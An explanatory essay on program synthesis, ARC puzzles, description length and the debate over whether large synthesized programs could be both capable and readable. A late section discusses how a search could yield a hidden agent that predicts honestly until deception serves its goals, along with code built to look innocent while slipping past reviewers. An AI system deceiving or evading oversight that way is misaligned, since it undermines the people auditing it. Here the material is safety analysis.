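# Program synthesis and program search as a route to transparent general reasoning

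## What program synthesis is, and what it means for a program to be transparent

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program that meets a specification. A person states what the program should do, for instance with a few worked examples, and software searches for code that does it. In their survey *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) distinguish synthesizers from compilers, which translate a program that somebody has already written in full instead of searching a space of possible programs for one that fits. The most visible product of the field is probably FlashFill, which Microsoft released in Excel 2013. The user reformats one entry of a column by hand, for example turning an email address into a first and last name, and FlashFill constructs a small text-processing program from that example and runs it on the other rows.

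Some researchers hope to extend program synthesis from tidying spreadsheets to general reasoning, which would then happen in code that people can read rather than in the weights of a neural network (the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, which mean little to a reader individually). How far this can go depends on whether synthesized programs can compete on open-ended tasks, where nobody knows beforehand what kind of program will be needed, and whether the programs stay understandable once they are large.

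### Examples, descriptions and scores

Examples are the easiest specification to give, but they are very ambiguous. Gulwani and colleagues point out that FlashFill's language may contain millions of programs that fit the single example "John Smith" → "Smith, J.", most of which do not do what the user intended. A program that always prints "Smith, J." would also fit. Program induction is synthesis from examples with the further requirement that the program be right on inputs outside the examples. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (Ferré, 2023) treats "program synthesis" and "program induction" as synonyms, but the distinction is worth keeping because much of the difficulty lies in meeting that further requirement.

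A program can be described far more exactly with a complete specification in formal logic. Early systems took such a specification, used a theorem prover to prove that a program satisfying it exists, and then extracted the program from the proof. The extracted program is correct by construction. However, a complete logical specification is often about as hard to write as the program itself. A description in ordinary English is much easier to write, but it is ambiguous.

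With a score, the person supplies only an automatic test of how good a candidate program is, without giving the answers or describing them. Genetic programming, for example, keeps a population of programs, randomly changes and recombines them, and keeps the high scorers for the next round. Scoring suits problems where nobody knows the best answer, such as finding a faster version of an existing routine. The search usually has no natural end point, because a better program may always exist.

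### A grid puzzle and a program that solves it

Much of the recent research uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of grid puzzles. François Chollet, who introduced it, wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that ARC might best be understood as a program synthesis benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the benchmark's first two versions. Each task has two or more demonstration pairs (the median is three), each with an input grid and the correct output grid. It also has one or more test inputs, for which the solver must produce the output. Grids go up to 30 rows by 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. Every task follows a different, unstated rule, and the solver gets two attempts at each test input.

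Here is a small invented puzzle in the same style, with digits for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
Demonstration 1             Demonstration 2
3 3 . . .       2 2         . . 6 . .       . . 2
3 . . . .  ->   . 2         . . 6 6 6  ->   2 2 2
3 . . 4 .       . 2         . . . . .
. . . 4 .                   1 1 . . .
. . . . .                   . . . . .
```

Demonstration 3             Test input
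. 5 5 . .       2 . .       . . . . 7
. . . . .  ->   2 2 2       . 1 . . .
. . . 8 .       2 . .       . 1 . . .  ->   ?
. 8 8 8 .                   . 1 1 1 .
. . . 8 .                   . . . . .
```

The rule is to take the largest shape, cut it out, flip it left to right and paint it colour 2. As a program:

```
shapes  = find_shapes(grid)
biggest = largest(shapes)
picture = crop(biggest)
flipped = mirror(picture)
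answer  = recolour(flipped, 2)
```

On the test input, the second line selects the L made of 1s and leaves out the single 7. The remaining lines turn the L into a 3×3 grid with 2s down the right side and along the bottom.

The five functions stand in for a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of task. Real ARC languages are much like it. *CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) uses one by Michael Hodel that has functions for mirroring a grid, filling all cells of a colour and locating groups of cells. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) introduces one with 91 functions, about half of which concern objects and the relations between them. Its program for one real task finds every plus-shaped yellow cluster and paints it light blue.

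A DSL contains much human knowledge about the task before any search begins. `find_shapes` is useful because a person already knew that ARC puzzles are about shapes. According to Butt and colleagues, the winner of the 2020 ARC competition reported poor results with a DSL designed around the training tasks, and better results after also designing it around the public evaluation tasks. So when a synthesizer solves a puzzle in five steps, whoever chose the functions deserves some of the credit.

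### How fast the search space grows

The simplest way to find the five lines is enumeration: write out every program in the language in some order, run each on the demonstrations, and keep those that reproduce all the outputs. Suppose the language has 50 functions and a program is a chain in which each function acts on the result of the one before. Then there are

$$50^5 = 312{,}500{,}000$$

chains of five steps. At a million tests a second, a computer gets through them in a little over five minutes. Chains of ten steps number $50^{10}$, or about $10^{17}$, and at the same speed they take roughly 3,100 years. The wall arrives quickly in between: six steps take more than four hours, seven take nine days, and eight take a year and a quarter.

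These figures understate the search time because they ignore arguments such as the colour in `recolour`. If every function took one of ten colours as an argument, each step would offer 500 choices and the five-step search alone would last about a year. A million tests a second is also optimistic for programs that manipulate grids. In one of their settings, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues scored an average of 3,251 candidates per run in an average of 100 seconds, or around thirty a second. At that rate, the five-minute search would take more than three months.

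Gulwani and colleagues report that the best system of its kind in 2017 could search a space of $10^{79}$ programs, with a lot of clever pruning. Finding an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard function for computing file fingerprints, would mean searching a space of $10^{5943}$ programs. In a language with unrestricted loops, the general synthesis problem is undecidable, meaning no procedure can solve every instance of it.

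Practical systems therefore avoid searching most of the space. They can rule out some programs mechanically. For example, `largest` needs a collection of shapes as its input, so the system can discard any chain that gives it a single cropped picture. Another approach is to turn code fragments that recur across solved tasks into new functions, which can shorten a ten-step solution to three or four steps. Adding a proposer, a component that suggests which programs to try first, has changed the field most. Today the proposer is usually a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code.

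A language model does not remove the need for search. Barke and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Free LLM Approximation for Guiding Program Synthesis*, asked GPT-4o for ten programs in a DSL unfamiliar to it, and none was entirely correct, so they used the model to guide a combinatorial search. But the gain from good suggestions can be very large. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, took wrong answers that people had given to ARC puzzles and looked for small edits to the correct program that would reproduce each one. Trying every possible one-line edit meant more than 16 million edits, about 40,000 for each program, and reproduced 26% of the wrong answers. A language model given the puzzle and the wrong answer could change several lines at once, and reproduced about twice as many. With only fifteen suggestions per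 answer, it recovered 89% of the matching programs that the exhaustive search had found.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also ran their evolutionary search without a language model. In three runs on each of 120 tasks from ARC's second version, it never found a program that reproduced all of a task's demonstrations.

### Why shorter programs, and how to measure short

Since many programs fit any handful of examples, a synthesizer needs some way to choose among them. The usual preference is for short ones. The minimum description length principle turns this into a formula: choose the program $P$ that minimizes

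$$L(P) + L(D \mid P)$$

where $L(P)$ is the number of bits needed to write the program down, and $L(D \mid P)$ is the number of further bits needed to write down whatever in the data $D$ the program fails to explain.

In the puzzle above, picking one function out of 50 takes $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits, so the program's five functions take about 28 bits. The colour in the last line adds 3.3, for a total of about 31.5. The program reproduces all three demonstrations, so no further bits are needed to correct its output. A "program" that simply stores the three output grids needs about 70 bits, at 3.3 bits for each of their 21 cells, and it gives no answer for the test input. Replacing `largest` with `topmost` leaves the original program's length unchanged and still gets the first two demonstrations right, but it fails the third, where the topmost shape is the pair of 5s. Spelling out the nine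 cells of the correct output adds about 30 bits, which brings the total to about 61, nearly twice that of the original program.

At least one other program does just as well. Suppose the language also has a function `group_by_colour`, which groups all cells of one colour whether or not they touch. Replacing `find_shapes` with it in the first line gives a program that has the same length, fits all three demonstrations and even gives the same answer on the test input, so there is no basis in description length or this puzzle for choosing between the two. They would give different answers on a grid with one colour scattered in many small dots.

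This kind of ambiguity is a large part of why real ARC tasks are hard for program induction. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found a program that reproduced every demonstration for 106 of the 120 tasks, but they solved at most 68, so for at least 38 tasks a program that fitted every demonstration was still the wrong rule. The second attempt partly guards against this, and their system uses it for the best-ranked program whose answer on the test input differs from that of the first.

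Working systems mostly use rougher versions of the formula. Butt and colleagues sorted candidate programs by how many demonstrations each reproduced and then by length. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes a method that minimizes a program's prediction error plus a penalty for every grammar rule used in writing it.

Program length should be used as a guide with some caution. It depends on the language. If the language had a single function for the entire rule, the program would be 5.6 bits long, but the puzzle would be no simpler. Relying too heavily on length can also favor wrong programs. The programs that LeGris and colleagues matched to people's wrong answers on ARC's training tasks were on average 19% shorter than the correct programs, compared with 5% when the same procedure targeted the right answer. In one puzzle, the correct program tries eight rotations and reflections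 and keeps the one that agrees with the surrounding cells, while programs for two common wrong answers apply only one fixed flip or rotation. Most of the programs for wrong answers reproduced none of the demonstrations, which is the kind of mistake the formula's second term penalizes.

A short description doesn't have to be readable either. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, which minimizes the description length of a single puzzle by training a tiny neural network on it. The training produces 76,000 numbers.

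### Direct prediction

Instead of writing a program, a neural network can output the answer grid itself. ARC researchers call this transduction, or more plainly direct prediction, and they call program-writing induction. For the puzzle above, a network would take in the three demonstrations and the test input and produce the nine cells of the answer, and it might well get them right. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using networks with the same architecture and training problems. Writing programs worked better for precise computation and for combining several concepts, while direct prediction worked better for fuzzier perceptual problems.

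A solver can run the five-line program on the demonstrations and learn before submitting anything whether it fails there. The solver can't test a directly predicted grid this way, because the demonstrations have different outputs. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), what a system learns in direct prediction is never separate from the act of predicting, so no rule exists that could run on its own. A person can tell the `find_shapes` and `group_by_colour` programs apart by looking at the first line, even though they agree on every grid in the puzzle. To tell apart two networks that differed in the same way, somebody would have to think of the right test grid or work out the rule from the weights.

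The boundary is less sharp than the two names suggest. Test-time training adjusts a network's weights on the demonstrations of the task it is about to solve, and Chollet and colleagues describe the adjusted weights as a program for that task. This is fair in a broad sense of "program", but nobody can read such a program, and the hope described at the start depends on programs that people can read.

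### Three meanings of "transparent"

Transparency is roughly the degree to which a person can work out what a system will do, and why, from its parts. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that people use the word for several different properties, and distinguished three of them.

Simulatability is the strictest. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The five-line program passes easily on a 5×5 grid because anyone can do the five steps with a pencil. Lipton distinguishes two ways a program can fail. It may be too long to hold in mind, or it may be short but take too many calculations to follow. The same five lines are already tedious to work through by hand on a crowded grid of 900 cells.

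A program is decomposable if each part (every input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. The five lines here do well because their functions have descriptive names, but names can hide choices. For example, the name `find_shapes` doesn't show whether two cells that touch only at a corner belong to the same shape. The puzzle doesn't settle this either, because in every grid the cells of each colour already join along their sides, so both rules yield the same shapes. A reader has to open the function to find out. In the language of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, a named option sets the rule for corners, but the plainly named function `holes` contains about ten lines of code that call an image-processing library. Fitted numbers cause a different problem. Chaudhuri shows a program that labels "sniffing" in videos of laboratory mice. Most of it can be paraphrased in plain English: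 if two mice are close together they are sniffing, and otherwise they are sniffing if their accelerations are similar. But the program also contains coefficients such as −.0007 and .0055, which can't be paraphrased this way.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that produced the model, and whether anyone can prove in advance that this procedure will work on new data. The text of the five-line program is not enough to tell, because the answer depends on how the program was found. If a shortest-first enumeration found it, then no chain of four steps or fewer in that language fits the demonstrations, and on the next puzzle the same search will find a fitting five-step chain if there is one. The chain may still be wrong on the test input. If a language model suggested the same program, neither guarantee holds. Lipton notes that modern deep learning lacks this kind of transparency,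 and that humans have none of the three kinds.

In Lipton's view, a model made of rules or code is not necessarily transparent, and an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. Whether large synthesized programs would have the same problem is disputed.

### The program, the search and the proposer

Understanding a program synthesis system can mean understanding any of three things. The first is the finished program, here the five lines. The second is the search that found it, meaning which candidates the system tried, which it rejected and why, and why it stopped. The third is the proposer that guided the search.

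In principle, people can inspect the search, because a computer can record every candidate and its score. Few people will read a record of several thousand rejected programs, but it is still useful for checking, for example, whether the search generated the `group_by_colour` version and rejected it on a tie-break, or never generated it.

A program can also differ from the process that produced it. LeGris and colleagues typically found more than one program that reproduced a given wrong answer exactly (the median was two), and they caution that such a program is not a description of how the person arrived at the rule. The same caution applies when a language model writes code. The code determines what will happen when it runs, but it need not record the considerations that led the model to write it.

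Reading the five-line program is enough to predict what it will do to a new grid, whether it came from an enumeration, a language model or a person. But reading it helps very little in predicting what the system will write for the next puzzle. That depends on the search and above all on the proposer, which today is usually a neural network with the kind of unreadable weights that the synthesized program was supposed to replace.

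## Arguments over whether large learned programs would be capable and readable

If a language model could write, once, a program that then reasoned without it, the model's unreadable weights would matter less. People could study the program before using it, and use it without deploying the model. Nobody has built a general reasoner this way. So far there are a few proposals and a long argument, much of it on research forums, about what a program containing as much knowledge of the world as a person has would look like.

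### Proposals for a reasoner written in code

Juliano (2019), in *Position Paper*, made the strictest demand for readability. The paper proposes "transparent machine learning", in which a system learns by writing and rewriting source code instead of adjusting weights. Its first requirement, ahead of even efficiency, is that an engineer of reasonable skill can understand and modify the result. Juliano had no algorithm that could do this and expected early versions to write incomprehensible code. In a mock-up of their output, functions have names like `_EB29F654701535CC` and take up to nine unnamed numbers.

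Juliano calls the task of turning this into legible code the labeling problem. The program would need better names, data structures and algorithms that programmers already know, and comments that explain its purpose. Juliano thought good comments might require general AI, which made the plan look rather circular in 2019. Language models now routinely write names and comments for code, so the remaining doubt is whether they are right.

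In 2024 Segerie and Gédéon, of the French Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, proposed a way of using language models for this, which they called constructability. Development starts from a plainly coded system. A language model adds features and corrections one at a time as pull requests, proposed changes that a reviewer must accept before they enter the main code. Automatic tests, other language models and people check the changes. Where plain code can't do a job, the system may use a small neural network with one narrow task. The strong coding model stays in the laboratory, and only audited code leaves. Segerie and Gédéon also prefer many specialized programs to one general agent, so a household robot would have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog.

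Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, proposed in 2025 to build only a world model, meaning a representation of how the world works with no goals of its own. People would consult it for knowledge they lack. Ruthenis argues that such a model could be readable even if it knew far more than any person:

- People understand complicated things in chunks. They think of a body in terms of organs, tissues and cells, and of a large program in terms of modules and functions. Each step is simple enough for working memory once the earlier steps are in place.
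- This works because the world itself has layers, and most of what matters about the lower layer shows up in a short summary at the higher one.
- A layered description is also a compressed one, since a regularity stated once at a high level needs no repetition below. A strong enough compressor working on varied data should therefore find the layers.
- If the compressor measures description length in a language people can read, such as Python, opaque solutions become expensive. A neural network written out in Python has to pay for every weight separately.

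The compressor might still invent concepts that no person has. But it would have to define them in Python, or in terms of other concepts defined in Python, so a reader could start anywhere and follow the definitions back to something familiar. Ruthenis compares reading such a program to understanding a complex codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

The compressor does not exist. Ruthenis divides the job of designing it into learning an abstraction from many examples, recognizing known abstractions in unfamiliar forms, and cutting raw data into pieces from which learning can start. Only preliminary ideas existed for the last of these. Ruthenis's optimistic estimate for the whole job was three to five years.

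### Ten million concepts and a hundred million lines

Segerie and Gédéon estimate how large a program with human-level knowledge might be. Someone who learns one new concept a minute for 20 years learns 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, the program would have 100 million lines, about the size they give for macOS.

The arithmetic is right if the learner never sleeps:

$$60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 = 10{,}512{,}000$$

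The total falls to 7 million concepts if we count only 16 waking hours a day, and to 3.5 million if we count only eight hours of study. One concept a minute is also very fast, so the estimate is, if anything, too high.

The estimate of ten lines per concept is more doubtful. Ten lines are plenty for "wet pavement is slippery" if the program can already detect wet pavement. But nobody knows how to recognize wet pavement in a photograph with ten lines of code, and Segerie and Gédéon themselves used small trained networks to detect petals and stems in their image prototype. The estimate also omits interactions between concepts. Ten million concepts form about 50 trillion pairs, and if only one pair in a million needed special treatment, that would add 50 million pieces of code.

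Writing that much code is probably the least of the difficulties. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that Google's codebase took 600,000 person-years of work (30,000 engineers for 20 years), and quote a forecast that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work. Language models have become much better at programming since then. Checking the code is a more serious problem. At one line a second and 40 hours a week, a person would need about 14 years to read 100 million lines, and real review is much slower. Segerie and Gédéon would leave most of the checking to other models and to tests. They cite SQLite, a widely used database with 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that ratio, 100 million lines of code would need 59 billion lines of tests.

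The chess engine Stockfish is their best evidence that a program can become very capable without becoming enormous. Between versions 1 and 10, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. At that gap, the newer version should take about 99% of the points against the older one. But chess has simple, known rules, and Stockfish gets much of its strength from searching enormous numbers of positions, so a short program can play very well without containing much knowledge. Stockfish is therefore weak evidence about domains where a program has to know millions of things. It also stopped being plain code in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

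Segerie and Gédéon use the term "non-connectionism scalability" for the uncertainty over whether general, human-like performance needs densely connected networks or whether something more modular could match it. They concede that writing a better Go player than AlphaZero from scratch might be much harder than writing all of Google's code. To support their view, they note that researchers have extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that were new to grandmasters, and taught them to some grandmasters. This shows that people can understand at least some of what such a network has learned. Someone would still have to write those concepts as code and test how well the code plays.

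### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known reason for expecting plain code to lose. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he concluded from decades of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat systems built on researchers' own knowledge. Computer vision is a good example, described in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026). For years the best systems relied on elaborate hand-designed feature detectors and used learning only in a fairly simple classifier at the end. Then networks trained directly on raw images overtook them.

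Segerie and Gédéon reply that the lesson favors computation and search, and that deep learning is only one way of using them. Their plan would use plenty of both. They are right about the lesson, since Sutton names search and learning as the methods that keep improving with more computation, and one of his examples is the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov through massive search. But he objected to building in human ideas of how a domain works, and constructability seems to do this indirectly. Reviewers must understand a change before it enters the code, so the system can't easily outgrow the concepts they have or can learn.

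Ruthenis's compressor would avoid this complaint because nobody specifies which concepts it should use. But Sutton's essay also holds that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, while Ruthenis's approach assumes nearly the opposite.

Others have guessed how large the handicap would be. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, commented under evhub (2019), *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, that there was a big gap in effectiveness between designing models on understood principles and the usual methods of machine learning. A critic of Ruthenis's agenda offered a wild guess of about four generations of language models. On this guess, if people understood a world model taken from a future GPT-10 as well as they understand their own, it would be about as useful as GPT-6. The critic argued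 that skilled people can't explain much of what they know, such as a scientist's sense of which experiment to try next. Ruthenis answered that everything people consciously know, including all of science, is already in a form they can inspect, and that a superhuman model in the same form would still contain a great deal of new knowledge. Both could be right, because a world model might teach people a lot and still perform worse than a network at most tasks.

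Scaling curves would be the most useful evidence. If a readable system kept improving with more computation, about as fast as a network on the same task and without anyone adding concepts by hand, the bitter lesson would be no reason to prefer the network.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

Furman hypothesizes that deep learning succeeds because it is already a tractable form of program synthesis, in which training searches for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. Furman does not claim to have originated the idea and describes it as common among researchers at leading laboratories.

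The theoretical model for it is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It considers every possible program that fits the observations and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight proportional to

$$2^{-\ell}$$

so that a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. This is the same preference for short descriptions as in the minimum description length principle, applied to all programs at once. Over any sequence of data, its total prediction error exceeds that of any rival a computer could run by at most a constant, and the constant depends only on how complex the rival is. Unfortunately no computer can carry it out, and even the known approximations take exponential time.

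Furman's clearest example is a small network that learns to add numbers modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7 because the count starts again at 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network sees perhaps 30% of them. At first it gets the training pairs right and does no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on unseen pairs jumps to nearly perfect. Inside the weights, researchers found a method. The network places each number on a circle, adds numbers by adding angles, and gives each possible answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$ a score roughly like

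$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for a few frequencies $k$. When $c$ is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. For wrong answers the terms partly cancel. The network had replaced something like a lookup table with a compact procedure, although both fit the training data and nobody had told it how to add. Furman also cites an image classifier, InceptionV1, in which a detector for cars combines the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies.

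The hypothesis would also explain why the same network can generalize from real photographs but only memorize photographs with random labels, since only the real labels can be produced by a short program. However, cases as clean as modular addition are rare, and Furman says that important parts of the theory are missing. Programs are discrete, while weights vary continuously, so it isn't clear where one program ends and another begins. It is also unclear how small adjustments to weights could find programs that systematic search can't reach. These adjustments don't find all such programs. Functions from cryptography that imitate randomness have short programs, but if network training could learn them efficiently from examples, it would break the cryptography.

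A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory objected that the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that programs are fancy curves. Furman replied that polynomial regression also fits curves, but only within one narrow family that a person has picked, whereas a deep network can represent practically any function that a computer can compute efficiently. The commenter later considered the compositional picture almost obvious, and expected networks to be about as modular as living things, which are modular in many ways but have plenty of strange connections. This may be the more useful prediction, because strange connections make code hard to read.

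If Furman is right, the tasks that networks do well have comparatively compact programs, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to write such programs explicitly. However, "compact" may only mean smaller than a lookup table, so the programs could still be billions of lines long. The hypothesis is less encouraging about readability. Furman likens interpretability researchers to neuroscientists who study a game console's processor by measuring individual transistors. They would never find the game's subroutines, even though the chip is running a program. If networks contain programs that nobody can read, then being a program does not make something readable. Extracting explicit code from a large network without losing accuracy would support both the hypothesis and the hope for readable reasoning. A long record of failure would count against the hope but only weakly against the hypothesis,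 since Furman expects the programs to be in an alien form.

### What the labels are doing

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that people often feel they understand code because of its labels. His example is a textbook diagram of causes and effects. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram looks clear, but its mathematics doesn't use the words. The same diagram could describe how the season affects the temperature of a bedroom and how much somebody exercises, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the words, the model would make the same calculations, but nobody would know what it described.

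For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. Someone who draws a diagram by hand makes these connections in advance. In a learned model, somebody has to find out what each variable tracks, just as they would for a neuron, and a variable called `tree` is no more certain to track trees than an unnamed neuron is. Labels may even do harm by convincing people that they understand a model when they don't. Wentworth suggests that deep learning's victory could be lucky in this respect, because at least everyone can see that the networks are opaque.

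The argument is weaker for programs whose inputs are symbols with a known meaning. If somebody renamed the functions in the five-line puzzle program `f1` to `f5`, a patient reader could recover their meaning by reading their code or running them on a few grids, because everything they do comes down to operations on colored cells. The same is true of a program that sorts a list or multiplies matrices. Wentworth's problem is worst for a model that learns from camera images, because the meaning of a variable in such a model depends on how it behaves across a vast range of scenes.

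Commenters on Wentworth's essay mostly ended up treating the difference between networks and explicit models as one of degree. A model whose builders optimize each part for a job they have defined, such as finding lane markings, is easier to follow than one optimized as a whole, though it may perform worse. With an explicit probabilistic model, researchers also know from the start what procedure it uses to draw conclusions. They would count it as major progress to discover that a neural network was running the same procedure on some huge internal diagram, even if they couldn't read the diagram.

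A later review of the essay argued that a program's advantage in readability depends on its size. If a program needs 5 unlabeled parameters where a network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, the program may still be better in some sense, but nobody can understand either. Researchers could measure some of this directly by removing the names from a large synthesized program, asking people or language models to propose a meaning for each variable, and testing on new data whether the variables behave accordingly. They could do the same with the neurons of a network of similar ability and compare the success rates.

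### A world model a billion times larger

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has raised the question of size most forcefully. He accepts that a synthesized model of handwritten characters can be readable, but in the same discussion he worries about a program that models the whole world, including the usual color of tires, how people dress, and which inequality might help in a mathematical proof. Such a program might be "a billion times more complicated", and he doubts that it would still be readable. He also doubts that anyone could automatically attach English names to a great physicist's hunches at work, or to whatever Martin Luther King Jr. drew on in writing a speech. Byrnes agrees that a deep network would be even worse, but he objects to treating this as a reason for optimism about programs.

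A researcher in probabilistic programming replied that large, useful and understandable models already exist. The researcher cited Unity, a video game engine with a configurable physics model; Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms images; and GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread across the world. Perhaps no one person fully understands any of them, but they are far easier to interpret than a neural network. They are a good answer to a slogan proposed elsewhere in the thread, that a model simple enough to interpret must be too simple to be useful. Byrnes also thought the slogan exaggerated, and would say only that such a model is too simple for general AI.

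The examples are weaker as an answer to Byrnes's worry. People built these systems over many years and mostly knew what each part was for before they wrote it, so they could name the parts first and write code to fit, whereas a search produces code before anyone has named its parts. The researcher who gave the examples acknowledged that using program synthesis to build anything similar was still in its infancy. The examples also cover domains for which science already had a theory, and there is no comparable theory of speechwriting.

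The size of a large learned program may matter less to its readability than how much its parts depend on one another. A billion separate facts like "tires are usually black" would make a program very long but still readable, because a reader could check each line without knowing the rest. Juliano therefore allows a program to keep large amounts of information in separate data files, which people can analyze even if they can't take it all in, and requires only the code to be legible. Even for hundreds of billions of lines, Juliano suggests adding more people, as the software industry does. This works as long as the parts have few connections, but when every part depends on many others, each new reader has to understand most of the program before they can help.

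Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, predicts that the parts of large learned programs would be heavily connected. He guesses that a human-level AI, translated into readable form, would have so many modules and interactions that no team could understand it. He calls this "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", where the superintelligence is the training process. His prediction concerns systems that training has optimized only for capability. Segerie and Gédéon would reject a tangled pull request, and Juliano would make legibility a requirement of the search, so neither method would produce such code if it worked. Juliano acknowledges that the search might then miss the most capable programs because none of them meets the requirement. But Juliano thinks it more likely that the search would find them and that people would understand the code but not its output, which might be too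 advanced or come too fast to follow.

Other researchers expect the internals of capable systems to be easier to understand than Dai does. According to evhub, Olah imagined turning a network into code that might be as large as the Linux kernel but that people could still understand. Dai doubted this in the comments, partly because networks work with continuous quantities and the kernel with discrete ones. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's, answered that people understand numerical algorithms too, and proposed testing success by whether the readable version could replace the network without affecting accuracy. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) reports that Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, expected AI systems to become more interpretable as they grew more powerful, because they would use more of the features that people use. Olah shared this expectation only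 up to a point, and thought that concepts beyond human ability would take more and more effort to learn.

These predictions could be tested. Researchers could take a series of increasingly capable synthesized programs and count how many other functions a reader must open to predict the effect of changing one. If the number stays about the same as programs grow, Juliano's remedy of adding readers should work. If it rises with program size, Dai is right, and good names won't help much.

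### When the shortest program is the obscure one

Ruthenis's plan has a particular difficulty, because it relies on compression to produce readable code. Compression and readability often agree, for example when one named function replaces twenty copies of the same code. They can also conflict. Here are two Python tests for whether `y` is a leap year:

```
y%4==0 and (y%100!=0 or y%400==0)

y%(4,16)[y%25<1]<1
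```

The first is the rule as people learn it: every fourth year, except century years that aren't divisible by 400. The second gives the same answer for every year and uses 18 characters instead of 33. It works because a multiple of 25 is a leap year exactly when it is also a multiple of 16, which few readers would see without working it out. A search that only minimized length would return the second.

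Critics of the agenda have pointed out that Python may be more readable than C, but some Python programs are very hard to understand, and sometimes these are the shorter ones. The plan seems to need a language in which everything compressible is also readable, which is a much stronger requirement than being usually readable. In reply, Ruthenis expressed hope that the programs that describe the universe are not of the obscure kind. Ruthenis expects some mess from programs that save space through tricks like the one above, but thinks practical measures could clean it up.

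Juliano had already warned against relying on compression, because whatever guides the search, whether description length or accuracy, may work against the programs that are easiest to understand. Juliano therefore thinks the search must account from the beginning for what people find legible. This gives up much of the appeal of Ruthenis's idea, which is that readability would come from the structure of the world and nobody would have to define it. Researchers could get some evidence about who is right from a modest experiment in which they compress data from several fields with known laws, as far as current methods allow, and check whether the shortest programs contain textbook concepts or tricks like the multiples of 16.

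### Programs with ends of their own

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has described how a search might return a program that people can't follow and that works against them. Someone might search for a program that has predicted well in the past, in order to use its future predictions. One kind of program that predicts well contains an agent, which has goals and chooses its outputs to further them. The agent predicts accurately because the search discards programs that don't, so past data can't distinguish it from an honest predictor. When conditions change and accurate predictions no longer serve its goals, it may start giving answers that do.

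In Solomonoff induction, a search for simple programs can produce something as complicated as an agent, because a program's length does not limit its running time. A short program could specify the physics of a simple universe and run it until intelligent life evolved, and the inhabitants might then try to influence whoever was using the program's output. No real computer could run such a search. Christiano was fairly convinced that the problem is real for Solomonoff induction and unsure about practical methods. He suspected that selecting only for computational efficiency would avoid it, since an agent wastes effort working out that it should predict well, and a program that simply predicted would be faster. If he is right, preferring short programs and preferring fast ones could have very different effects on safety.

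Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that training could make AI systems deceptive or power-seeking without anyone intending it, a danger he does not see in ordinary deterministic software. A program found by search runs like ordinary software, but no programmer intended each of its parts, and it was shaped by a score, as a trained model is. Ordinary software is probably reassuring more because programmers wrote it deliberately than because it is code.

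Readability would be the main protection. Anyone can read a five-line program for grid puzzles and confirm that it is too short to contain an agent, but a program of 100 million lines could easily hold one. Segerie and Gédéon deal with this danger largely by adopting the working hypothesis that they can neglect deep deception, which they think people overestimate. The only safeguard against it that they know of for a general superhuman system is formal proof inside giant simulations. Yet their plan confines the coding model because nobody can guarantee its safety, while the code it writes leaves the laboratory. One reader of the proposal brought up the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious. Because a malicious line can look just like an honest mistake, a reviewer may have to catch every bug to catch every malicious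 line.

Ruthenis wants to avoid agents altogether by producing a world model that has knowledge but no goals. Ruthenis recognizes that anything optimized so strongly could be dangerous, as could the process optimizing it, and names this as a possible reason to abandon the agenda. Auditors could learn something about the danger well before anyone builds such a system. One team would hide a harmful goal in some synthesized programs of increasing size and in some networks of similar ability. Another team would try to find it without being told which ones were affected. If auditors reading code lost their advantage over those examining networks at a few thousand lines, reading the code would be a poor safeguard for a program of 100 million lines.

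## Experiments with systems that learn libraries of reusable code

The compressor that Ruthenis wants does not exist, but researchers have built much smaller ones. These take a few dozen or a few hundred short programs, find code that recurs in them, and turn it into new functions that later programs can call. Experiments with this kind of library learning give some evidence on whether the new functions make it possible to solve harder tasks, and whether people would recognize the functions.

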